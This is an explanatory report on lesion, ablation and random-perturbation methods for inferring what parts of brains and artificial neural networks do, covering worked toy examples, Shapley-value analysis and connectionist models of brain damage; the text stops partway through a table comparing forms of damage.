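# Random Mild Perturbation versus Ablation for Finding What Parts of a Network Normally Do

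## What lesions, ablations and random perturbations are

In a lesion experiment, a researcher damages or removes part of a brain, observes which abilities suffer, and infers what that part normally does. Neurologists reason the same way about patients after a stroke, a tumour or an infection. Physiologists run these experiments on animals, either causing lasting damage (a lesion) or silencing tissue temporarily with a drug, cooling or light (an inactivation).

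Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed this method. These networks consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and each unit turns its weighted inputs into a number, called its activation, which it passes on. Ablating a unit means removing its contribution completely by replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2018) reported on deleting neurons from deep networks, singly and in groups, and credited the approach to neuroscience's long study of brain damage.

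In both settings, removing a part can push the rest of the system into an abnormal regime, a state it doesn't enter in ordinary operation. The resulting failure may then have little to do with what the part normally does. Some researchers therefore prefer weaker or random disturbances, such as adding a little noise to the activations or damaging a few random connections. To judge whether these show more accurately what the parts normally do, we first need to examine the inference that lesion experiments rely on.

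### From deficit to function

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, recount how the neuropsychologists Warrington and Shallice described four patients with brain damage from herpes encephalitis. The patients had great difficulty identifying or naming living things, such as a spider or a duck, and generally did better with objects such as an umbrella or a wheelbarrow. Taken alone, this might only mean that living things are harder to name, so that any damage would affect them first. But Warrington and McCarthy reported two stroke patients with the opposite pattern, and difficulty alone cannot explain both. Opposite deficits like these are among the better evidence that two abilities depend on at least partly different machinery.

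If performance on a task falls when a part is removed, then the task needs that part, at least under the conditions of the experiment. This does not show that the part's job is to perform the task or some step of it. The part may be permissive, meaning that it must be active for the behaviour to occur but supplies no information for it.

Inferring a part's function from the deficits its removal causes leads to little error in a machine with one part per function. Brains and trained networks are distributed systems, in which many interacting parts carry each function and each part serves several. Removing one part may therefore cause several deficits at once, with no indication of which, if any, reflects what the part does. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two parts can do a job, removing one produces no deficit, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude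 that neither matters. Some networks also show self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the missing one within the same run.

The Tel Aviv researchers Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin measured how far a function can spread even in a very small network. In Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, the subjects are simulated agents on a grid that must stand still on a piece of food for exactly *K* steps before eating it, which requires them to count. Ten neurons control each agent. The researchers disrupted the neurons in every possible combination, 1,024 in all, and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides the performance of a team fairly among its members. From these contributions *c* they computed an index of distribution for the *N* neurons:

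*D* = 1 − σ(*c*) / √((*N* − 1)/*N*²)

Here σ(*c*) is the standard deviation of the contributions. *D* is 0 if a single neuron makes the entire contribution and 1 if every neuron contributes equally. *D* rose as the agents had to count for longer, so the same kind of network can be fairly easy or fairly hard to understand from single lesions, depending on the task.

One remedy is to disrupt parts in combination. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) found that contributions estimated from multiple lesions predicted the effects of lesions significantly better than the classical single-lesion approach did, and they questioned whether single lesions are adequate for even simple neural systems. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so researchers can test only a sample of them in larger systems. Combined lesions can expose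 redundancy, but they remove more of the system at once and do not keep the rest in its normal state.

### Diaschisis and the howling radio

In 1914 the Zurich neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the word diaschisis for changes in how the nervous system works at a distance from a local lesion. A region that loses its input from the injured site can become less active even though it was not directly harmed. *Shock, diaschisis and von Monakow* explains that the idea was to separate the symptoms of the lesion itself from temporary ones caused by depressed activity in connected regions. Diaschisis is an early name for an off-target effect, a change in parts other than the one manipulated.

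Clinicians took an interest in the idea because it might explain symptoms that the lesion itself could not fully explain. According to the review *Diaschisis* (2014), the first imaging studies, in the late 1970s, only partially confirmed its clinical significance, but more recent work has made it central again to understanding brain function. Remote effects are real, but how much they contribute to a given deficit has to be measured case by case.

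The British psychologist Richard Gregory raised a broader objection in a 1961 chapter called "The Brain as an Engineering Problem". Removing a component from a machine shows what the rest of the machine does without it, which need not resemble what the component did. Gregory retold the argument in an interview for Web of Stories, using the example of a radio. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling. The remaining circuit produces the howl, perhaps because some of the amplifier's output now feeds back into its input.

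Removal can still be useful. An engineer with the circuit diagram could work back from the howl to the role of the missing part, but only because the diagram already explains how the whole radio works. For a brain or a large network, that explanation is usually what the researcher hoped to get from the experiment.

### The operations and their formulas

In an artificial network, the researcher can specify a disturbance exactly. In the formulas below, *a*(*x*) is the activation of a unit on input *x*, *w* is the weight of a connection, and the arrow means "replace with". The symbol ε stands for a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

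| Operation | Formula | Random? | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | *a*(*x*) → 0 | No | Nothing; removal is complete |
| Mean ablation | *a*(*x*) → average of *a* over many inputs | No | Nothing; removal is complete |
| Resample ablation | *a*(*x*) → *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is another input, picked at random | Yes | Nothing; removal is complete |
| Added Gaussian noise | *a*(*x*) → *a*(*x*) + ε, or *w* → *w* + ε | Yes | σ |
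| Multiplicative noise | *w* → *w*(1 + ε) | Yes | σ |
| Random deletion | *w* → *mw*, where *m* is 0 with probability *q* and otherwise 1 | Yes | *q* |
| Scaling | *w* → *sw*, with *s* between 0 and 1 | No | *s* (lower is stronger) |

Zero and mean ablation are the usual forms of removal, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on self-repair in language models, points out that mean ablation is quite different from resample ablation. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces a unit's activation with its average and measures one effect. Resample ablation instead uses activations that the unit produced on other inputs, and the researcher averages the resulting effects. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the rest of the network responds linearly, which trained networks generally do not.

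Random deletion can apply to single connections or to whole units. For a unit, all outgoing connections share the same *m*, so the unit either works normally or drops out. Guest and colleagues contrast this with noise on activations, which blurs the pattern of activity across a layer, whereas deletion removes parts of it entirely. Scaling weakens everything in proportion, which amounts to turning down the gain of the units. It is the only form of damage in their survey that gives the same result every time. With the others, a single setting of σ or *q* can damage a network in many different ways, so the researcher has to repeat the lesion and average the results.

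Adding noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight can swamp the weak connections while hardly changing the strong ones. Multiplicative noise, which multiplies each weight by 1 + ε, disturbs each connection in proportion to its strength, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

The interventions in the table can also be classed as hard or soft, a distinction from the theory of causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces the rule for computing a variable with a constant, and a soft intervention as one that replaces it with some other rule. Within a single run, the three ablations are hard because they replace the unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Adding noise to an activation or scaling it by *s* is soft because the unit still responds to its input, though less reliably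 with noise and less strongly with scaling.

### Size, randomness and naturalness

A disturbance can be mild, random or close to normal operation without being the other two. People who argue for "mild random perturbation" tend to treat these three properties as one virtue.

It is sensible to measure the size of a perturbation to a single unit against the unit's natural variation, the spread of values it takes in ordinary operation. By this measure, noise is mild at a tenth of that spread but not at ten times it, regardless of its absolute size. For a population, size can instead mean the share of units lost. Deleting units with *q* = 0.1 is mild for the layer as a whole, even though each deleted unit is lost completely.

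Losing a tenth of the units may not have the same effect as weakening all of them by a tenth. *Built to Last* (2018) used a computational model of the moth's sense of smell to compare ablation with a more lifelike injury, swellings on nerve fibres that can degrade a neuron's signal without abolishing it. Among the roughly 30,000 receptor neurons, whose outputs the next stage pools, individual differences averaged out, and ablation predicted the effect of the lifelike injury well. In the next stage, which has about 60 specialised processing sites, ablation no longer matched the lifelike injury and did much less harm than the large-population theory implied. A part of a network that contains few units, each with its own function, is probably more like the second stage than the first.

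Random describes how the researcher chooses a perturbation, not how mild it is. Scaling all weights by 0.95 is mild but not random, while *The Hydra Effect* lists noise, which is random, among the standard ways to ablate an activation. The benefit of choosing perturbations at random is that the researcher can average over many draws, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary direction of damage.

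An intervention is natural to the extent that it leaves the network in a state that occurs in normal operation, and no replacement value does this for every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warns that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would probably hurt performance drastically, even if the unit mattered little. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that zeroing a component may introduce disruptions that do not occur naturally in the model, and *The Hydra Effect* considers zero typically out of range for networks trained without randomly switching parts off. Yet in the 2018 paper's test on image classifiers, zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation. A plausible reason is that units in such networks often output exactly zero, which would make zero an ordinary value, while the mean may be rare.

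Resample ablation sets a unit to a value it does take on some input, but the network as a whole may end up in a state that never arises naturally, because the inserted activation comes from one input and everything around it from another. Independent noise has a similar problem, because units that normally rise and fall together no longer do so, even if each stays within its own range.

This report uses "stochastic lesioning" as an umbrella term, not the name of one established method, for random disturbance short of complete removal: added noise, random partial damage, or the random deletion of a fraction of units. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues use the phrase for a specific procedure in which a neuron fires at random but keeps its usual average rate. By the definitions in the table, this is a complete ablation, because the neuron's firing no longer depends on the input. It preserves the neuron's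 average rate but destroys the timing of its firing. Vocabulary is also unsettled elsewhere. *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia*, a review of language-deficit models, had to propose its own coding scheme for "computational lesions", a term it extends to changes in a model's external input.

### Two positions

The case for removal is that it tests necessity. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as often a first step, valued for its simplicity, in determining whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour. If the behaviour survives complete removal, the component was not necessary for it in that setting. A weaker disturbance cannot establish this, because a behaviour that survives when a component is weakened by 10 per cent may still fail when it is removed. Removal also tends to produce large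 effects, which are easier to detect, and the researcher does not have to choose a strength. Defenders of removal can add that abnormal states are partly due to technique, since a better replacement value makes them less likely.

Supporters of mild perturbation want to know what a part contributes while the system is working normally. Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin (2003), in *Controlled analysis of neurocontrollers with informational lesioning*, modeled a lesion as a noisy channel between a neuron and the rest of the network, and could make the noise arbitrarily small. As they reduced it, the neurons' estimated contributions tended to approach limiting values, which the researchers took to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact network. Varying the strength of a disturbance also yields a dose-response curve, which plots effect against strength and can show whether performance declines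 steadily or collapses at some threshold. However, a small disturbance may have an effect too small to measure, or redundant parts may absorb it, so a null result is weak evidence that the part does not matter.

Some of this disagreement arises because one side asks whether a system can work without a part, while the other asks what the part does in the intact system. The rest is an empirical dispute about how often removing a part makes the system abnormal enough to mislead researchers, and whether small perturbations avoid this problem while remaining informative.

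## When removal misleads and what a small perturbation measures

In a system of one or two parts, a researcher can know exactly what each part does before running any experiment. Such systems are too simple to resemble a brain, but they make it easy to see when a method gives the wrong answer and why.

### Slope, curvature and the size of the step

Researchers usually score an artificial network by its loss, a number *L* that is low when the network's outputs are good. Suppose a layer has activations *a* on some input and a researcher changes them by a small amount ε. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a point, gives the new loss:

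*L*(*a* + ε) ≈ *L*(*a*) + *g*·ε + ½ εᵀ*H*ε

The gradient *g* contains the slope of the loss for each activation, which is how fast the loss rises as that activation increases. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each activation, which is how quickly the slope changes as that activation changes. Its off-diagonal entries describe interactions, or how the slope for one activation changes as another changes.

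Now let ε be independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ on every unit. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the slope term averages to zero. The product of the noise on two different units also averages to zero. Only the squared terms remain, and each averages σ². To leading order, this gives:

average change in *L* = ½σ² tr(*H*)

variance of the change = σ²‖*g*‖²

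Here tr(*H*), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*, and ‖*g*‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The average damage from noise therefore measures curvature, and the spread of the damage across draws measures slope.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) applies the formula for the average to a network's weights. It averages the increase in loss over many Gaussian perturbations and divides by σ². As σ shrinks, the result approaches half the trace of the Hessian, rescaled because the noise added to each weight is proportional to that weight's size.

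Average noise damage can miss how much the network relies on a unit at its current setting, because increases and decreases in the loss cancel. Suppose unit A has a slope of −2 and no curvature, while unit B has no slope and a curvature of 2. With σ = 0.1, noise on A changes the loss by 0 on average and noise on B raises it by 0.01, so average damage ranks B above A. Yet raising A by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2, while raising B by 0.1 increases it by only 0.01. A's influence does appear in the individual draws, where the loss change has a standard deviation of 0.2.

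A researcher can recover the slope by testing each draw of noise twice, once as ε and once as −ε. Half the difference between the two changes in loss gives the slope term, and their average gives the curvature term. Another option, used in *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025), is to average the exponential of *t* times the change in loss, then take the logarithm and divide by *t*. This gives increases in loss more weight than equally large decreases, so the slope no longer cancels. For small *t*, the result is the usual curvature term plus ½*t*σ²‖*g*‖².

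The average damage from milder noise also takes more draws to estimate. For a layer with ‖*g*‖ = 1 and tr(*H*) = 10, noise at σ = 0.1 causes average damage of 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so four draws bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. At σ = 0.01, the average damage is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the same relative precision takes 400 draws. Making the noise ten times weaker therefore requires a hundred times as many draws, unless the researcher uses paired draws.

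Average damage has a useful meaning in the common case where the loss is half the squared difference between an output *y* and a target *t*. The curvature for an activation is then the squared slope of the output plus a term proportional to the error *y* − *t*. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) analysed noise on a network's inputs and showed that the error term vanishes at the optimum, to the order of the approximation, if the network is flexible enough to predict the average target for every input. In a well-trained network, average noise damage therefore reflects how strongly the output responds to a unit, even where the slope of the loss is zero, but the output can respond strongly to a unit that carries no information. For example, an output slope of 3 and noise of σ = 0.1 give an average damage of 0.045, whether or not the unit carries information.

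Removal takes a finite step. Zero ablation of unit *i* moves its activation from *a*ᵢ to 0, so the same expansion gives:

change in *L* ≈ −*g*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + ½*H*ᵢᵢ*a*ᵢ²

When a unit is removed, the slope term no longer cancels, because the step has a single direction. The activation sets the length of the step, so the terms left out of the expansion may not be small. Suppose units A and B both normally output 3, and the expansion with their slopes and curvatures stays accurate down to zero. Removing A then raises the loss by 6, and removing B raises it by 9. Removal puts A close to B, although A looked irrelevant under noise.

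In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla tested how well a local formula predicts the effect of removing parameters, using a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that recognised handwritten digits. They estimated that setting a parameter *u* to zero would increase the loss by ½*hu*², where *h* is the curvature of the loss with respect to that parameter. The formula assumes that training has finished (so the slope is zero), that parameters do not interact, and that the loss is close to quadratic. They then deleted parameters in order of predicted increase, smallest first.

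The predicted loss closely matched the measured loss for about 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the parameters, and then diverged from it. Le Cun and colleagues say this happened because interactions between the deleted parameters became more important, and because the later deletions involved larger parameters, for which the loss was no longer quadratic. The 30 per cent figure is favourable because the least important parameters were deleted first. Many of these were presumably close to zero already, so even removing them completely changed them only slightly. When the researchers deleted parameters at random instead, performance was so bad that they could not plot it on the same scale.

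The expansion for small noise can also be inaccurate. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies it to networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The slope of such a unit changes abruptly at zero, so the paper uses a σ small enough that the noise is unlikely to push any unit across that point. The problem is worse for a threshold unit, which is either silent or firing. Its slope and curvature are zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the expansion predicts no damage from noise and misses all the actual damage, which occurs when noise pushes the unit across the threshold.

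### A constant input and an informative one

A threshold unit with two inputs, *b* and *s*, fires if *b* + *s* > 1.5. The input *b* is always 1, and *s* is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the unit fires exactly when *s* is 1. Accuracy here means how often the unit's output still matches the original value of *s*.

Input *b* is therefore permissive, whereas *s* is instructive, meaning it supplies the information about when to fire. A good method should distinguish between them.

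| Disturbance | Accuracy when *b* is the target | Accuracy when *s* is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 50% | 50% |
| Scaling by 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.2 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Multiplicative noise, σ = 0.2 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Mean ablation | 100% | 50% |
| Resample ablation | 100% | 50% |
| Added noise, σ = the input's own standard deviation | 100% | 84% |

Zeroing either input keeps the sum at 1 or below, so the unit never fires and is correct only when *s* is 0. From these results alone, a researcher would conclude that the two inputs do the same job.

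Small noise also fails to distinguish *b* from *s*. The sum is always 0.5 away from the threshold, which is 2.5 standard deviations when σ = 0.2, so noise pushes it across the threshold about 0.6 per cent of the time. Because the unit responds only to the sum, accuracy is the same at every σ whichever input receives the noise, falling to 84 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 69 per cent at σ = 1. Scaling doesn't distinguish the inputs either. Scaling either one has no effect on accuracy until the factor drops to one half, at which point accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

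Multiplicative noise makes the constant input *b* seem more important than the informative input *s*. It disturbs *b* on every trial but *s* only when *s* is 1, since a multiple of zero is still zero. Noise on *b* therefore causes twice as many errors as noise on *s*.

Three of the disturbances in the table do distinguish *b* from *s*. Resample ablation replaces an input with its value from another trial, which never changes *b* because *b* is always 1, but changes *s* half the time. Mean ablation also leaves *b* at 1, but it sets *s* to 0.5, which brings the sum exactly to the threshold and keeps the unit silent. Noise scaled to natural variation leaves *b* unchanged because its standard deviation is zero. The standard deviation of *s* is 0.5, and noise of that size moves the sum to the wrong side of the threshold about 16 per cent of the time.

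In this example, the successful disturbances work because they change each input only as much as it varies in ordinary operation. They leave *b* untouched because it never varies. Mildness cannot explain their success, since two of them are complete removals and the third uses noise two and a half times as strong as the noise that failed. Nor do they all keep *s* at values it normally takes, since *s* is never 0.5 in ordinary operation.

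A researcher can learn more by choosing the replacement deliberately. Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention as fixing a variable at the value it would have on a different input. If every replacement for *s* comes from a trial with the opposite value, the unit's output is always wrong because it follows the replacement. This shows both that *s* controls the unit and which value makes it fire. Resample ablation gives a weaker result because half its replacements leave *s* unchanged.

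The same problem arises in a real machine. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes how Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which video games it could still start. Some transistors seemed specific to particular games, but transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading".

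Matching natural variation can also mislead, because the variation depends on which inputs the researcher samples. Suppose *b* signals that an animal is awake, and the researcher tests only awake animals. Then *b* is constant across the sample, so resampling it has no effect and *b* appears to do nothing. Zeroing *b* would still show that the unit depends on it.

### Two interchangeable units

Redundancy causes a different problem. If two units feed an OR gate, the system works as long as at least one of them is intact, so removing either unit alone has no effect.

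Random deletion can expose them. If the second unit is deleted with probability *q*, removing the first makes a difference only when the second has already gone, so the average effect is *q*. At *q* = 0 the experiment is an ordinary single removal, and the effect is zero. Averaged over every value of *q* from 0 to 1, the effect is:

∫₀¹ *q* d*q* = ½

This is the first unit's Shapley value, the measure that Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used for their counting agents. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define it for experiments of this kind. Let *v*(*S*) be the performance of the system when only the parts in the set *S* are intact. Imagine starting with no working parts and restoring all *n* of them one by one, in some order *R*. The contribution of part *i* is the improvement in performance when its turn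 comes. Its Shapley value is the average of that improvement over all *n*! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_R [*v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*) ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*ᵢ(*R*))]

Here *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of parts that come before *i* in the order *R*. The OR gate has only two orders, and each unit contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last, so its value is ½. Fakhar and Hilgetag, who applied the method to a small game-playing network, list the properties that make this division fair: functionally interchangeable parts receive equal values, a part that never contributes receives zero, and the values add up to the performance of the intact system.

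The average over orders equals the average over *q* because giving each part an independent arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, makes all orders equally likely. If part *i* arrives at time *p*, each other part has already arrived with probability *p*, independently of the rest, which is the same as deleting each other part with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Averaging over the arrival time of part *i* therefore means averaging over all deletion probabilities, for any system and any number of parts. A researcher can estimate the Shapley value of part *i* by repeatedly drawing *q* uniformly between 0 and 1, deleting each other part with that probability, and measuring how much performance drops when part *i* is also removed.

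This supports random deletion, but not mild random deletion. With five interchangeable units, removing one matters only if the other four are gone, which happens with probability *q*⁴. At *q* = 0.1 the average effect is 0.0001, too small to detect in most experiments, while at *q* = 0.9 it is 0.66. A more redundant system needs heavier damage to reveal what its parts can do. Half the weight in a Shapley value comes from values of *q* above one half, where the system has typically lost most of its other parts. The Shapley value divides credit fairly across many damaged states, most of which never occur in ordinary operation.

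If the two units feed an AND gate, which needs both, removing the first matters only when the second is intact. The average effect is then 1 − *q*, which again averages to ½ over all *q*. The OR and AND gates therefore give their units the same Shapley values, although removing one unit alone does nothing in the OR gate and destroys performance in the AND gate. The curve against *q* distinguishes the gates, because the effect rises with *q* for OR and falls for AND.

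Kaufman and colleagues studied a biological system in which parts depend on one another, the repair of DNA in yeast after ultraviolet damage. They had survival data for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five knocked-out genes, estimated the others statistically, and condensed the results into a formula with four genes:

performance = *e*(0.26*d* + 0.17*c* + 0.12*a* + 0.20*cd* + 0.15*ad* + 0.10*ac*)

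Each letter is 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is knocked out. The following figures come from applying single removal and the Shapley formula to this equation.

| Gene | Loss when it alone is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* (*e*) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| *REV3* (*d*) | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| *RAD24* (*c*) | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| *ELG1* (*a*) | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The single losses add up to 2.45, though the intact system's performance is only 1. Each term in the formula needs two or three genes, so single removal attributes the whole term to every gene in it. With the OR gate, the error is in the opposite direction, and the single losses add up to zero. Both measures rank the yeast genes in the same order, so in this system single removal distorts only the amounts.

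Added noise can miss redundancy even more completely than removal does. Suppose the OR gate has a smooth output, *y* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂), and both activations are normally 1. The slope and curvature for each unit are then zero, and the only non-zero entry in the Hessian is the interaction between the two units. The trace doesn't include interactions, so independent noise on both units causes no average change in *y*, whatever its strength. To detect redundancy, a researcher has to disturb the redundant parts together. Adding the same noise to both units, for example, lowers the average output by σ².

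In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin tested combined lesions on a ten-neuron network that they had designed to include redundancy, feedback and other difficulties. Single lesions missed the importance of three neurons with redundant roles. Their algorithm, which estimates contributions without using the Shapley value, identified all the important neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Those 64 were either light, with up to a 20 per cent chance of damaging each neuron, or heavy, with more than a 90 per cent chance. The algorithm then predicted performance under 230 combinations ranging from no damage to complete damage, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with actual performance. A modest sample of light and heavy lesions can therefore be enough to identify the important neurons and predict performance, though this result comes from a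 network whose difficulties the researchers had designed themselves.

### Small and large pushes in a system with two states

Brains feed their activity back into themselves, as do some artificial networks, so the effect of a disturbance can grow or fade after the disturbance itself has ended. A system with a single variable *x* is enough to show both outcomes:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. It is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so the system can rest at any of these values. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable and separates them, because the system moves to 1 from any positive value and to −1 from any negative value. Suppose normal operation is *x* = 1.

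A push of −0.5 moves the system to 0.5. There *x* rises at a rate of 0.375, and the system returns to 1. Close to 1, a deviation shrinks at twice its own size per unit of time, so it decays as e^(−2*t*). A small push can therefore measure how strongly the system returns to its normal state. A push of −0.5 is too large to measure this exactly, because the system takes about 1.7 units of time to come within 0.05 of its resting value, while the rule for small deviations predicts about 1.2. The recovery does not reveal the other stable state at −1.

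A push of −1.5 moves the system to −0.5. There *x* falls at a rate of 0.375, and the system ends at −1. The final change is larger than the push and lasts after the push ends. This experiment reveals the second state and, together with the smaller push, shows that a boundary lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But it gives little information about what keeps *x* at 1. A researcher who records the system afterwards is studying the state at −1, just as someone who listens to Gregory's howling radio is studying the circuit that remains.

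Random pushes can still move the system out of its normal state. If they come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 2.3 per cent carry the system past 0 and leave it at −1, while the rest leave it at 1. The average final value is 0.95, which looks like a slight decline, though no run ended there. Reporting each outcome separately would show the two states.

A lasting lesion is more like a permanent change to the equation than a push. Suppose it removes a constant input of strength *c*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *c*. With *c* = 0.3, the system settles at about 0.79, a moderate decline from 1. With *c* = 0.4, it falls to about −1.16, because the upper resting state disappears once *c* exceeds about 0.385. If the researcher then restores the input, the system settles at −1 instead of returning to normal. A slightly larger loss can therefore shift the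 system into a different mode of operation instead of causing a slightly larger deficit. Whether a disturbance is mild depends on how long it lasts as well as on its size. Only a series of lesions of different strengths would show where the shift occurs.

### The strongest case for removal

In several of the calculations above, a small disturbance fails to reveal a large dependence. The threshold unit's output depends entirely on *s*, yet noise of σ = 0.1 on *s* causes only about three errors in ten million trials. In an experiment of 10,000 trials, the researcher would almost certainly see none. Weakening *s* by 10, 20 or 40 per cent would also have no effect. A researcher who extrapolated from these results to complete removal would predict perfect performance, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

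Real systems can absorb small disturbances too. Language models have activation plateaus, ranges over which an activation can change with little effect on the output. In the moth simulation in *Built to Last*, damage to inhibitory neurons partly offset damage to the excitatory neurons alongside them.

Removal is also the only test of whether a network needs a part, however much data a researcher collects from mild perturbations. Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit-recognition network, which halved the number of parameters. The average squared error on the training examples rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer of the test examples. This showed that the layer was expendable, and that how important a part appears depends on the measure of performance.

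Whether a part is necessary depends on the state of the rest of the system. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the Sprague effect, in which one brain lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or completely restores it. After the first lesion, the damaged region looks necessary, but the recovery shows that the behaviour can occur without it. Necessity can also change over time, as when songbirds recover their song after permanent damage to a region whose temporary silencing disrupts it. A single removal therefore shows only that a part is necessary while the rest of the system is intact and has had no time to adjust.

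For some purposes, a researcher needs to know how a system behaves after part of it is removed. This is true of a surgeon deciding whether to take out a piece of brain tissue, or an engineer deciding whether to delete a layer. The state after removal may be abnormal, but the patient or the network will have to function in it.

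## Comparing kinds of damage in small networks

By the end of the 1980s, psychologists were damaging artificial networks in several ways to model patients with brain injuries. Their experiments tested whether the form of damage affects the result.

### The early finding of equivalence

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to produce the meaning of a written word. They then removed a small share of its connections or units, or added random noise to its activations, to try to reproduce deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly always make visual errors too, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". The damaged network also made both kinds of error, so a patient who makes both doesn't necessarily have two separate injuries.

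Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, explain that networks suit this kind of experiment because they spread knowledge over many units and connections, so partial damage lowers performance gradually. An earlier network linked 20 three-letter words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. When researchers removed single intermediate units, only 1.4 per cent of its responses were wrong.

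Plaut and Shallice also compared cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights, and found that all three caused equivalent deficits. They attributed this to attractors, which are stable states that a network settles into when its input stays constant. In their network, each word's meaning had its own attractor. Any kind of damage distorted the attractors, so the network sometimes settled into a related but wrong meaning.

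John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a similar conclusion with networks that had learned rules with exceptions. According to Guest and colleagues, Bullinaria and Chater tried five kinds of damage: scaling all weights, subtracting a constant from them, adding noise to them, removing units and removing connections. They attributed the differences between these to chance in how the damage fell. They found that in larger networks, scaling was the least noisy approximation to the other kinds.

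A short calculation shows why scaling can stand in for cutting connections. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get *S* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and a researcher cuts each connection with probability *q*. The new sum has:

average = (1 − *q*)*S*

variance = *q*(1 − *q*) Σ*w*ᵢ²*a*ᵢ²

If each connection is cut independently with probability *q*, a unit's total input is on average the same as if every connection were scaled by 1 − *q*. When *n* inputs contribute equally, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is √(*q*/((1 − *q*)*n*)). With *q* = 0.1, this is about 11 per cent for 10 inputs and 1 per cent for 1,000. For a unit with many similar inputs, cutting a tenth of the connections at random is therefore almost the same as weakening all of them by a tenth.

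The calculation also shows that the equivalence could fail when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because *S* is then small and the random spread can be larger than the sum. Added noise has a different effect, since it leaves the average of the sum at *S* and changes only the spread. The early results were therefore not guaranteed to hold for other networks.

### Opposite deficits from one semantic network

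Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues later argued that the form of damage could matter a great deal. They wanted to explain why two diseases that damage similar, though not identical, parts of the brain have different effects. Patients who have had herpes encephalitis often have particular trouble with living things, while patients with semantic dementia, a progressive disease, generally lose knowledge of all categories at about the same rate.

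Lambon Ralph and colleagues used a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which separate groups of units for an object's name, appearance and verbal description all connect to a central hub. When they cut connections at random, the network became worse at naming everything, as in semantic dementia. When they added noise to the weights, it did especially badly on animals, as in encephalitis. They proposed that cutting connections dims the network's representations, while noise distorts them. Distortion should impair performance more on animals, which have few distinguishing features and are easily confused with one another.

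Guest and colleagues tested this claim with two training sets. One, called P1, came with a published version of the model. They generated the other, P2, from the statistical template in the model's original description. Each set had 48 items in six categories: birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects. Each item consisted of 216 features that were either present or absent.

They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged each network ten times at every level of severity. They cut up to 50 per cent of the connections, or added noise drawn uniformly from a range that grew from ±0.05 to ±1. They also tried removing hub units and scaling the weights, which Lambon Ralph and colleagues had not done. To test naming, they fed the network an object's visual features, let activity circulate, and took the most active name unit as the answer if its activation exceeded 0.5.

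For each kind of damage, they plotted naming accuracy against severity, with one curve for animals and one for man-made objects, and measured the area between the curves. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for this area. A positive value means that the damage impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of man-made objects, and a negative value means the reverse.

| Damage | Trained on P1 | Trained on P2 |
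|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
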